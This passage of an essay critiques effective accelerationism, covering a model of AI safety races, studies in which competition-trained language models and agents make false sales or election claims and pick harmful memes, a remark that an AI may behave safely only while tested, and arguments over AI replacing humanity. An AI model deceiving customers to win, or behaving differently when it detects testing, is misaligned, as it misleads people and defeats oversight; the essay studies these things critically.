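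The teams stop cutting safety when both reach 0.5. If one team then cut to 0.4, its payoff would fall from 0.250 to 0.238, and if it went back up to 0.6, its payoff would fall to 0.243. Each team therefore gets half the payoff it would have had if both had stayed safe, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50 per cent.

With n teams, a tiny cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

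s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Five teams therefore choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider what happens when every team knows every other team's ability. The leader then needs only enough of a margin to stop the runner-up from overtaking. With e equal to 1, its safety level equals its lead, so a leader with an ability of 0.8 and a rival at 0.7 chooses a safety level of only 0.1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

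| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, abilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, abilities known to all | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, abilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, abilities known to all | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams greatly reduces the danger, as does a technology in which skill matters more than corner-cutting. If μ, the importance of skill, is 2, two teams that don't know their abilities choose full safety even when e, the enmity, is 1. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can slightly reduce it when each team knows only its own ability and skill matters a lot, because a team of low ability is then less likely to win.

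These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but a company might win customers by being safe. It also assumes that the first AI determines the outcome, while Verdon hopes for several systems of similar strength. And it counts an AI that works perfectly for a dictator as a success, which leaves out his main fear. The model does show that competitors who all understand the risk and want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

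### Training AI to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition has a similar effect on honesty. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each item, a model wrote two messages. Another AI, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of them preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each task, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new items against the original material.

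The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

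In five of the six cases, the model became more popular and less truthful. One trained model told customers that a watch case was made of soft silicone, a detail the product description didn't mention. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could reward an attractive claim but couldn't check it.

Some of these changes are small. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to about 27 out of 1,024, which El and Zou report as a 14 per cent rise. Their abstract includes that rise alongside a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but the gain came from the other training method. Qwen's false social media posts rose much more, from about 17 to about 49. Llama's false posts fell on the same task while it became more popular, so winning did not always require dishonesty.

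El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by life story. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric increased again, but false claims in the campaign statements did not increase on average. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but the test didn't measure how real customers would react after discovering that the silicone was invented.

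Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but several later studies cover related questions. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bid for contracts and then rewrote their own instructions based on the result. When the rules allowed deception, one Qwen model's share of wins rose from 12 to 56 per cent, and its bids contained more false claims. Even when nobody had mentioned deception, the models made false claims in at least 84 per cent of single-round bids, so competition did more to improve the Qwen model's lying than to cause it.

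Selection can lower quality even when no agent lies. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), one group of agents gradually produced shorter, less accurate work, although the experimenters had not told them how the market paid. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception among AI agents bargaining for money. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear change in behaviour after a short run of one common training method, and training aimed at honesty made a model lie less often.

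*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) gives accelerationists some encouragement. Ten models chose memes to post for points on a simulated social network. When the models were told that they had to hit a target to stay in the game, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. But in tournaments, the agents that behaved better finished higher. With a target to hit, GPT-5.1 chose harmful memes 61 per cent of the time, up from 39 per cent, and its return fell sharply.

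A market that kept its most successful agents might therefore have improved behaviour. Well-behaved agents did well on a network that removed some of the harmful posts, so the outcome also reflected the network's rules. But the removals did not deter agents, which kept choosing harmful memes at a high rate after losing a post.

### When regulators fail

Accelerationists can accept all this and reply that central control is worse. Andreessen's manifesto uses nuclear power as its example. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for each unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, even counting the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Yet after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators demanded expensive changes to plants already under construction, and they did not approve construction of any new reactors between 1978 and 2012. High interest rates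 and slow growth in demand for electricity also discouraged building, so the regulators don't deserve all the blame.

Germany is a clearer case because its government chose to close working reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year because power stations burned more coal and other fossil fuels.

Officials respond to incentives too. The public blames a regulator for an accident at a reactor it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths from the coal plant built instead. A regulator of AI would have the same incentives. If it delayed a model that could have helped find a cure for a disease, the patients who died would probably never know that the model might have saved them.

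So regulation can kill people, and advocates of regulating AI should count those deaths. But the same history contains a market failure. Coal was cheap partly because power companies didn't pay for the damage their smoke did to people's lungs. Nuclear companies had asked for a law limiting their liability for accidents, and Congress passed one in 1957. Both industries competed under government rules about who pays for harm, and some of those rules were bad.

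Markets in general also depend on rules. A company can't sell land unless the law settles who owns it, and customers trust a label partly because they can sue if it is false. El and Zou point out that invented product details could break American consumer law. Private companies set rules too. OpenAI's system blocked El and Zou from training one of its models on election material, though it had no similar block on sales or social media material. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes that online marketplaces use reputation penalties to discourage AI agents from lying. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), AI firms failed to regulate themselves in two simulated markets, and agents trained to do so did better than leading models.

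In a footnote to the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord imagine finding good rules through an archipelago of "network states", communities that form online and compete for members and money under different systems of government. People could leave a badly run state, and other states could copy a well-run one. This is a sensible way to discover good policies on schools or business taxes, because the people who choose a policy live with the results. It works badly for policies on viruses or rogue AI, which can cross borders. A state could attract AI companies by having the loosest safety rules while its neighbours bore most of the risk.

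### Mistakes that people can undo

Trial and error is the best part of the accelerationist case, but it relies on errors being survivable. Suppose that 100 companies each try a design with a 99 per cent chance of earning $10 million and a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million. If each company bears its own losses, the group can expect to gain $890 million, and the survivors learn from the failures. Now suppose that any single failure would ruin everyone. Each design is no more likely to fail than before, but it would be foolish to let everyone try, because the chance that all 100 companies succeed is only 37 per cent.

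Many of the harms from competition in AI are ordinary losses that can be remedied. If a company sells a watch case with a false description, it can refund the buyer, and a court can fine it. Other harms are harder to undo. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and no one would be left to learn from human extinction. Jezos and bayeslord argue that an adaptive society will outperform a static one "on sufficiently long timescales", but this can only happen if the adaptive society survives long enough.

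Bad regulation is usually easier to reverse. A parliament can repeal a law, and other countries can decline to adopt it, as France kept using nuclear power while Germany closed its reactors. Repeal can't bring back the people who died because of the delay, but society can still correct the mistake. But a world government with power over all large-scale computing could use AI to keep itself in office, and there would be no rival country whose results could show that its policies were wrong. Verdon's fear of central power is most reasonable in this case.

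He is less convincing when he argues that preventing the worst outcomes means losing the best ones too. Aircraft makers test new designs without passengers, and drug companies begin trials with a few dozen volunteers. Both keep experimenting while limiting how many people a failure can hurt. AI developers can do the same only if a dangerous system fails during testing, and a system that can recognise a test may behave safely until the test is over.

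## From what will win to what should win

Someone could accept everything Jezos and bayeslord believe about physics, evolution and markets and still want to prevent the future they predict, just as a forecaster can predict a hurricane without recommending one. Premise 4, that we should favour whatever the process favours, rules this out. The strong version of e/acc needs this premise, unlike the moderate version.

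### The missing premise

In *Treatise of Human Nature, Book III, Part I* (1740), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then, without warning, switch to statements about what people ought to do. He asked them to justify the switch, because he couldn't see how the second kind of statement could follow from the first.

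Philosophers usually conclude that no "ought" follows from facts alone. The argument "This bridge is about to collapse, so you ought to close it" sounds complete because almost everyone already believes we ought to prevent deaths. A saboteur who doesn't believe this could agree that the bridge is about to collapse but deny that it ought to be closed.

With the missing premise written in, the argument for the strong version runs:

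- The universe favours civilisations that capture more free energy.
- *We ought to promote whatever the universe favours.*
- So we ought to promote civilisations that capture more free energy.

The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argue that the strongest replicator will win and assume that it should. Even if England's physics had completely supported the first claim, it would not have supported the second.

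Hume's point shows only that the missing premise needs its own defence, not that it is false. Some philosophers also think facts can sometimes imply an "ought". John Searle argued in 1964 that if a man has promised to pay five dollars, it follows that he ought to pay. But even if Searle was right, that duty comes from the human practice of promising, which gives us no duty to the universe because we have made it no promise.

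The phrase "will of the universe" makes the missing premise sound more plausible than it is. Hume distinguished three meanings of "natural" and argued that none of them separates virtue from vice. If "natural" means "not a miracle", everything people do is natural, and a law that bans large AI models is as consistent with thermodynamics as a data centre is. If it means "common", intelligent life is one of the least natural things known, since nearly all of the universe is empty or lifeless. If it means "not made by people", both the law and the data centre are unnatural.

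Verdon tries to do better by arguing that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of persistence. This would be a reason to aim at persistence instead if people cared about pain only as a warning, as they care about a smoke alarm. But many people who have lost a leg feel pain where the leg used to be. The pain doesn't warn them of anything, and they still have every reason to want it to stop. Pain may have evolved because it kept our ancestors alive, but explaining why we feel it doesn't give us a reason to care about survival instead.

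Land's argument that trusting anything above intelligence is self-contradictory has a similar weakness. People have to think to decide what to do. But Hume argued that reasoning moves people only by showing them something they want or how to get it. A poisoner needs intelligence as much as a doctor does. If Gandhi expected a pill to make him brilliant but also make him want to kill people, he could refuse it without contradicting himself, because he would be using his intelligence to protect what he cares about.

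### Spencer, Huxley and Moore

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer also tried to explain planets, living things and markets by a single law, under which everything develops from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied. He expected societies organised for war to give way to trading societies, and those to markets that need no government. He coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", and many people remember him as someone who thought the poor deserved to fail.

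According to Weinstein (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer*, this reputation is mostly wrong. Spencer was a utilitarian who took happiness to be the ultimate aim. He thought people would be happiest if each had as much liberty as everyone could equally have, and he defended strict rights to life and liberty on that basis. He used evolution to explain how people came to have moral feelings. In his view, groups whose members respected each other's freedom cooperated better, so they tended "to survive and spread". Weinstein traces much of the harsh language to *The Man Versus the State* (1884), an attack on creeping socialism.

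Spencer did not think winners were better, either. In 1872 the theologian James Martineau described natural selection as the survival of the better. Spencer replied in *Mr. Martineau On Evolution* that the law was not the survival of the "better" or the "stronger" in any ordinary sense. He had chosen "fittest" because what people would call inferiority often helps a species survive. His evidence was parasites, many of which have simpler bodies than their ancestors. He believed there were more species of parasite than of all other animals put together.

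Spencer shared Jezos and bayeslord's optimism about markets, but he would probably have rejected premise 4. He valued social evolution because he expected it to make people happier.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, took a darker view of evolution in "Evolution and Ethics", an 1893 lecture at Oxford. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist", he said. Evolution might explain why people have both kinds of feeling, but not which they should act on.

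He blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which suggests "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae.

Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on "combating" the cosmic process, his name for the struggle for existence and the wider changes it is part of. He thought a society makes progress by helping as many people as possible to survive, including the weak, who would otherwise die in the struggle. He was hopeful partly because people had turned the wolf's relatives into sheepdogs, so he thought they ought to be able to tame some of their own instincts.

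A few months later, the critic Leslie Stephen wrote in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* that if humanity has to fight the cosmos, one can't help fearing that humanity "may get the worst of it". Jezos and bayeslord would agree, but losing would not show that humanity ought to lose.

Huxley went too far when he said that goodness is in all respects opposed to what brings success in the struggle. Cooperation can spread by natural selection, and parents who care for their children leave more descendants than parents who don't. If nature is no guide to what is right, we can't work out what is right by doing the opposite of what nature does. Doctors, for example, sometimes help the immune system and sometimes have to suppress it.

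Ten years after Huxley's lecture, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore named the mistake the naturalistic fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* explains that he applied the term to any theory that analyses goodness in non-moral terms. Moore (1903), in *Naturalistic Ethics*, argued that calling conduct more evolved is different from calling it better, and accused Spencer of proving the first of some kinds of conduct and then announcing that he had proved the second.

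Weinstein thinks Moore misread Spencer. Moore was more hesitant than this suggests, because he also wrote that Spencer's main view seemed to be that pleasure is the only good and that evolution is the best guide to getting it. But he noticed that Spencer sometimes treated more life as better in itself, so long as it was pleasant on balance. These views can conflict. One billion people with twenty units of happiness each have twice as much in total as ten billion people with one unit each. Someone who cares only about happiness must prefer the smaller population, so anyone who prefers the larger one must value quantity of life for its own sake. Anyone who measures a civilisation by its energy use faces the same question of whether they value quantity for its own sake.

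Moore's argument also has a gap. "Water" and "H₂O" don't mean the same thing, yet chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Perhaps goodness could likewise turn out to be the growth of intelligence. But the chemists had evidence, and the nearest thing to evidence in ethics is what people conclude about particular cases when they think carefully. Premise 4 gives terrible answers in several of those cases.

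### A tumour, an empire and a machine that copies itself

A woman has a treatable cancer. Her doctor declines to treat it because the tumour's cells are outbreeding the healthy cells around them, and he thinks it wrong to oppose what nature favours. Almost anyone would say he should lose his licence.

An accelerationist can reply that the tumour is not a real winner, because it will die with the patient. Jezos and bayeslord want civilisation to grow, and healthy people help it grow. But suppose the patient is ninety and will never work again, and her treatment costs as much as a rack of AI chips. The chips would add more to civilisation's intelligence than she would. A hospital might reasonably refuse her the treatment if the same money would save three other patients, but it would be monstrous to refuse because the money would produce more growth elsewhere.

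People have long intervened in nature in this way. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives the example of infant death. For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up, and nobody now thinks parents and doctors were wrong to change this.

Conquest is a harder case for premise 4, because a conqueror can go on winning. An empire might invade a weaker country, kill a tenth of its people and then double what the land produces. If whatever wins should win, the invasion was right and resisting it was wrong. Moore mocked this way of thinking in 1903. He wrote that Europeans had supposed that "higher races" tend to outlast lower ones such as the North American Indians, and added that "we can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

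Accelerationists generally prefer trade to war, and they could argue that conquest is a bad way to grow. Trading partners keep their skills and their reasons to work, while an occupied country needs soldiers to hold it down. This is often true, but it makes conquest wrong only because it is inefficient. If an empire could efficiently kill its neighbours and put machines to work on their land, the objection would no longer apply.

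It is also unclear when anyone can declare a winner. The Mongols completed their conquest of China in 1279 and lost it in 1368, but their invasion did not become wrong when they lost. If only the final winner counts, nobody can say what is right until history is over.

In the last case, someone builds a machine that mines rock, captures starlight and copies itself, but feels nothing. After 37 doublings, the machines outnumber the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars. Once they capture 10³⁶ watts, they score 3.0 on the Kardashev scale, the same score as a galaxy full of friendship, music and science using the same power. By that measure their spread would be an enormous success, though it is hard to see what would be good about it.

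Unintelligent machines would score low on Verdon's fuller measure, which also counts intelligence per watt. But machines could be excellent engineers and still feel nothing. The *Notes* offer no evidence that conscious minds would outcompete such "zombies", and bacteria and viruses spread very well without any sign of an inner life. More importantly, the claim is only a prediction. If unconscious machines were going to win, Jezos and bayeslord would have to decide whether to welcome them. If they would not, they already value something besides winning, as they probably do, since they write of spreading "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars.

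A determined believer could accept all these conclusions and blame the discomfort on an evolved bias, as Verdon does with people's reluctance to accept the end of humanity. But curiosity, ambition and the wish to explore also evolved, and they presumably help make a growing civilisation attractive to Verdon. If an evolved origin discredits one of these preferences, it discredits the others too. And under premise 4, people should side with what evolution favours, so a believer has no obvious reason to overrule a feeling that evolution favoured.

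### If the outcome is inevitable

Jezos and bayeslord describe the growth of intelligence as something the universe favours and also as something people should help along. These ideas are hard to reconcile, because a certain outcome would need no help and its opponents couldn't stop it. If the outcome does need help, people have to decide whether they want it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives the example of someone thrown out of an aeroplane, who can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose whether to follow nature's preference, it can't be that strong.

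The best reply is that people can change the timing but not the direction. The *Notes* describe aiming to "accelerate the advent" of the technocapital singularity, which suggests that it will come anyway. Karl Marx took a similar position in 1867, when he wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". This is consistent, since a boat drifting downstream will reach the sea even if nobody rows, but rowing will get it there sooner.

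But a fixed direction is not a reason to hurry. Death is inevitable too, and few people take that as a reason to die sooner. Someone who wants the singularity sooner has to think it would be good, and premise 4 was supposed to show that it would be.

Hurrying would also gain very little by the strong version's own standard. If the growth of intelligence goes on for a billion years, a ten-year delay reduces it by about one part in a hundred million. Someone who cares only about that growth should accept the delay if it raises the chance of success by even one in a million. If success is already certain, nothing can raise the chance, but then the delay hardly matters. Delay does matter a great deal to people who are ill now and might live to see a cure, but that is a reason to accept the moderate version.

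The growth of intelligence could also be inevitable and still leave open most of what people care about. People may be able to influence which minds exist, what those minds value and whether any of them are human.

Jezos and bayeslord could drop the claim of certainty. They write that higher intelligence will be "statistically favored", and people can improve the odds of an outcome that is only likely. But opponents can also worsen those odds, so "accelerate or die" becomes one side's advice in a dispute rather than a law of nature.

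Moore doubted that evolution had any fixed direction. Natural selection is a law in the sense that certain results follow from certain conditions. The rise from simple creatures to human beings happened once, because conditions on Earth allowed it. In other conditions, he argued, the same law could produce human extinction. He thought people revered evolution because they confused this piece of history with a law of nature. Huxley expected evolution's upward course to peak and then decline.

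### Better defences

Premise 4 has more plausible versions. The most pragmatic is that only values that help their holders survive will last. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that believed in celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. Small differences in growth also add up. If two societies start at the same size, and one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 1 per cent, the first will be about 19,000 times as large as the second after a thousand years. An accelerationist can say that anyone who wants their values to matter in the distant future had better choose values that compete well.

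This is a serious warning. People who care about kindness or art should ask how a society that has them will defend and feed itself. But the warning gives them a reason to protect their values rather than replace them with longer-lasting ones, as a pacifist would if he took up conquest so that his community could survive.

The slower society also need not die out. Its share of the total shrinks, but it can keep growing unless the faster society takes its land. Whether that happens depends partly on laws and treaties. Factory owners who refused to employ children risked losing business to those who did, until laws against child labour removed the advantage. If unlimited competition would eliminate everything except the drive to compete, people who value anything else have a strong reason to limit competition.

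Another defence is that we have some reason to trust a process that produced minds and wealth. Two centuries ago most people lived in extreme poverty, and now fewer than one in ten do. Nobody planned this as a whole. Stopping economic growth in 1820 because no one could foresee where it would lead would have been a terrible mistake.

Moore allowed that one can believe without fallacy that evolution has brought progress so far, but he pointed out that this is a moral judgement, made by a standard other than evolution. People approve of the last two centuries because fewer children died and fewer families went hungry. By the same standard, they should stop trusting the process if it begins to do harm. Moore added that even if the more evolved is better on the whole, it need not be better in every respect, so one still has to examine each change.

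The record also looks better than it should, because only survivors can review it. More than 99 per cent of the species that have ever lived are extinct. Much of what people admire from the last two centuries, such as vaccines, the abolition of slavery and limits on working hours, came from resisting competition or selection. Some trust is still reasonable, and it should make governments slow to interfere with institutions that work. It should also make people wary of rapidly replacing the human workers, customers and voters those institutions have always depended on.

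The most convincing defence is that growth is a means to ends people already have. Energy heats homes, runs hospitals and pumps clean water. More intelligence could help cure diseases. This argument has no gap between "is" and "ought", because people's own aims supply the "ought", and economists and engineers can then work out how to achieve them. Moore accepted that studying evolution could likewise help by showing what is possible and how to get it, though he called this role "humble".

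A means is worth pursuing only as far as it serves the end. The average American uses more than twice as much energy as the average Spaniard and dies about five years earlier. The extra energy probably doesn't shorten American lives, but beyond a certain point energy use is a poor measure of how well people are doing. If some kind of growth were likely to kill everyone, this defence would become an argument against that kind of growth.

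Anyone who defends growth in this way has therefore given up the strong version for the moderate one. Verdon does so when he talks about AI that cures disease and extends life. But when he recommends judging the evolutionary competition from the outside, he can't appeal to what people want, so he needs premise 4 again.

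## Whether it would be good for AI to replace humanity

Nobody needs premise 4 to welcome AI successors. A future full of machines might be good because the machines lived wonderful lives, whether or not they had beaten anyone to get there. Premise 5, that the material of a mind doesn't matter and AI successors would count as success, can rest on this thought alone. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. The case for it usually combines three claims:

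- AI minds could matter morally.
- A future of AI minds could be as good as a human one.
- Humans should therefore step aside.

The last claim does not follow from the others. Most people believe that strangers' children matter as much as their own and could live equally good lives, but they don't conclude that those children should replace their own.

### Who wants AI to take over

The idea is much older than e/acc. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would inherit human culture and outgrow their makers, as children outgrow their parents. The prospect worried him less than it worried many others, because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, quotes this line in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025).

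Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly argued for something similar at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page also accused Musk of being a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. According to a Business Insider report quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Musk answered that he was pro-human.

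In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hosted an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "worthy successor". He uses the term for an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from one major AI company told the reporter that he didn't mind if humans died out, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. According to Futurism, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks that few people hold such views but that those who do have great influence.

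Moravec and Page took these positions long before e/acc existed, and Faggella runs his own project. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through trial, error and reward, also favours succession. He shares e/acc's dislike of central control, and in *The future of AI* he recommends "decentralized cooperation" instead. But he makes his own case, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

Members of e/acc disagree about whether AI should replace humanity. In the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord write only that "parts of e/acc", including Jezos, consider themselves post-humanists. A website promoting the movement went further, declaring "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, from 2023, describes two camps of accelerationists: naive optimists, who assume technology will stay good for people, and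 "honest extinctionists", who expect AI to replace people and would speed that up anyway.

Listing e/acc thinkers as patron saints doesn't make Marc Andreessen a successionist, though Vox counts him among successionism's powerful supporters on that basis. In his manifesto, he expects machines to serve people. Nick Land, whose ideas e/acc borrowed, is a much clearer case. Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who writes that Land has "zero interest" in preserving any human populations.

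Not all AI safety researchers oppose AI replacing humanity. *Why I am not a successionist* says that many of them would prefer a sufficiently well-aligned AI to humanity's own descendants, and rejects that choice even if the AI's future would contain more happiness.

### Whether AI minds could matter

Page's charge of "speciesism" comes from the animal-rights movement. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in the 1970s as a name for discounting an animal's suffering merely because of its species. If a machine could suffer, ignoring its pain because it ran on silicon would be just as hard to justify.

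Nobody knows whether machines can suffer. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) briefly argues that they could. Neurons appear to control everything people do, and engineers are getting better at building artificial parts that do the same jobs as neurons. A machine with the right structure should therefore be able to act as people do. People infer that other animals have feelings when their behaviour and its causes are similar to those in humans, so they should infer the same about such a machine. Shiller admits that a machine might act like a person without experiencing anything. Today's chatbots are a difficult case because they learn from human writing and would probably talk about feelings whether or not they had any.

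AI minds might even matter more than human ones. *Superhuman Moral Standing* discusses whether some future lives could deserve priority over ours, just as most people think a human life deserves priority over a frog's. A mind that felt a thousand times as much joy and pain as a person might be an example.

So Page may be right that being made of silicon is no reason to dismiss a mind, but Musk could agree and still oppose replacement. Someone who rejects racism gives weight to the interests of people of every race, and doesn't think one people should disappear when a more powerful one arrives. Alexander asks whether Native Americans would have been racist to object to English colonists wiping them out.

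According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has argued that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. If those systems are conscious, he has a good point. But people could avoid that wrong without going extinct, either by freeing the machines or by not building conscious ones.

### Whether the winners would be conscious

Jezos and bayeslord give no argument for their claim that unconscious intelligences would lose to conscious ones, but there is a simple one. Evolution tends to remove features that use energy and do nothing useful, and consciousness has survived in humans, so it probably helps with something. Conscious machines might have the same advantage.

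But consciousness may have helped animals only because of the way evolution built them. Aeroplanes fly faster than birds without flapping their wings. Chess programs beat every human player, and few people think the programs are conscious. Alexander points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AI systems have nothing like them.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the suggestion in the *Notes* that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. If it always does, highly intelligent "zombies" can't exist, so selection has none to remove. If they can exist, consciousness must offer some advantage apart from intelligence for selection to remove them, and Jezos and bayeslord don't identify one.

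In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how competition could eliminate consciousness. He imagined people who had copied their minds onto computers. A mind that was bad at arithmetic could hand its sums to a standard module that did them faster, and later do the same with negotiation and planning. Anyone who refused would fall behind. If the modules lacked whatever makes a mind conscious, people could replace themselves piece by piece until nobody conscious was left, while the economy kept growing.

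Even a small disadvantage in copying would matter. Suppose a conscious and an unconscious kind of AI start out equally common and do equally good work, but consciousness uses resources, so the conscious kind makes 1 per cent fewer copies per generation. After a thousand generations there would be about 23,000 unconscious systems for every conscious one.

Bostrom also considered a future in which minds stay conscious but stop playing, joking, dancing and making art. These activities may have evolved partly as displays of wit and skill, which are hard to fake and so help others judge a potential partner or ally. If minds could prove their abilities more easily, perhaps by letting others inspect their code, those that worked all the time could outcompete the playful ones.

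Minds that worked all the time might still be happy. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers not to assume that such a worker would feel the way they would if they never saw their families again. A mind made for accounting might love accounting. But competition would favour whatever motive made it work best, and that could be fear rather than enjoyment.

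In the same book Bostrom compared a rich society without any conscious beings to a Disneyland with no children. He offered this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and an accelerationist can fairly say that flexible intelligence might require consciousness. Until someone knows, though, replacing humanity would be a terrible gamble, even if the chance that the machines felt nothing were only one in ten. If they did feel nothing, every conscious mind they replaced would be lost, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

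### Whether a future without human values could be good

Conscious machines could also waste the future. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless its rulers inherited human values in detail. One of his examples was boredom. Machines could share every human value except the wish for variety and still create a dreadful future, because they might work out the best possible experience and then repeat it until the stars burned out.

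One reply is that human values will probably change dramatically over long periods with or without AI, as the research organisation Forethought argues. Much of modern Europe would shock a medieval bishop, but few Europeans today think he should have had the power to prevent it. Forethought also expects the future to fall far short of its potential by default, so a handover to AI would only have to turn out better than that.

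This is a reasonable warning against trying to freeze today's values. But the bishop and the modern European both get bored, love their friends and dislike pain, because evolution gave them similar brains. An AI might not share even these traits.

People also disagree about how much a good successor must share with humans. Alexander imagines machines whose art would baffle us as James Joyce's *Ulysses* would baffle a caveman, and he would be content with that. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* sets a stricter test, whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare, and calls a world where his work meant nothing to anyone a "horror".

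The Shakespeare test seems too strict. Intelligent creatures that never fell in love might find *Romeo and Juliet* incomprehensible and still have deep friendships and a passion for astronomy. Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing about machines with arbitrary goals than about minds that grew up on human culture and cared about it. But the argument shows that neither intelligence nor consciousness alone is enough to make a successor's future good.

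### The case for stepping aside

Shiller argues for human extinction in more detail than any of the others. His reasoning goes like this:

1. It is wrong to make ourselves richer by leaving later generations much worse off. Ignoring climate change is wrong for this reason, even though our choices also affect who meets whom and therefore which people are born.
2. So we have reason to care how well future beings live, whoever they turn out to be. If we should avoid making the future much worse for a small gain, we should also make it much better when the cost to us is comparatively small.
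3. We may one day be able to create artificial minds that fall in love and write novels but don't age, fall ill or treat each other cruelly.
4. Resources are limited, and the land and energy that support people could support these better lives instead.
5. So we should arrange our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller suggests that each generation could be smaller than the one before, and he does not want anyone to be killed or forced to stop having children. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He calls this gradual replacement the "good and decent thing" to do and leaves open whether it is a duty.

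He also answers several objections. If some hardship makes life more meaningful, he argues, designers could give artificial minds the right amount, which humans are very unlikely to have already. Improving humans instead might be harder than starting again, and their bodies would still need food and space. To anyone who values humanity for adding to the world's diversity, he replies that artificial minds could be far more varied than people, and that a few small human communities could survive.

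The weakest step in the argument concerns resources. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so machines that could live in space would lose almost nothing by leaving the whole planet to people. Jezos and bayeslord stress that most free energy lies far from Earth. That gives machines a good reason to go there, which they could do without humans disappearing. Forethought suggests a bargain in which present-day values govern the surrounding region of space, while distant regions go to whatever has the most value. Shiller's principle calls for sacrifices only when the benefit is large compared with the loss, so it would not support extinction in this case. His argument is stronger if the machines can't leave the Earth.

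Extinction might also harm living people more than he allows. Many care about having grandchildren, or about somebody carrying on their work and traditions. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial beings could help, because our lives mean more if human-like lives continue after we die. That is a reason to create artificial offspring, but people could have human children as well.

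Shiller's argument also fits poorly with e/acc because it assumes that designers can choose their creations' characters. Developers can't yet do this reliably. Learning how would take careful work on what AI systems want and feel, and a race would leave less time for that work.

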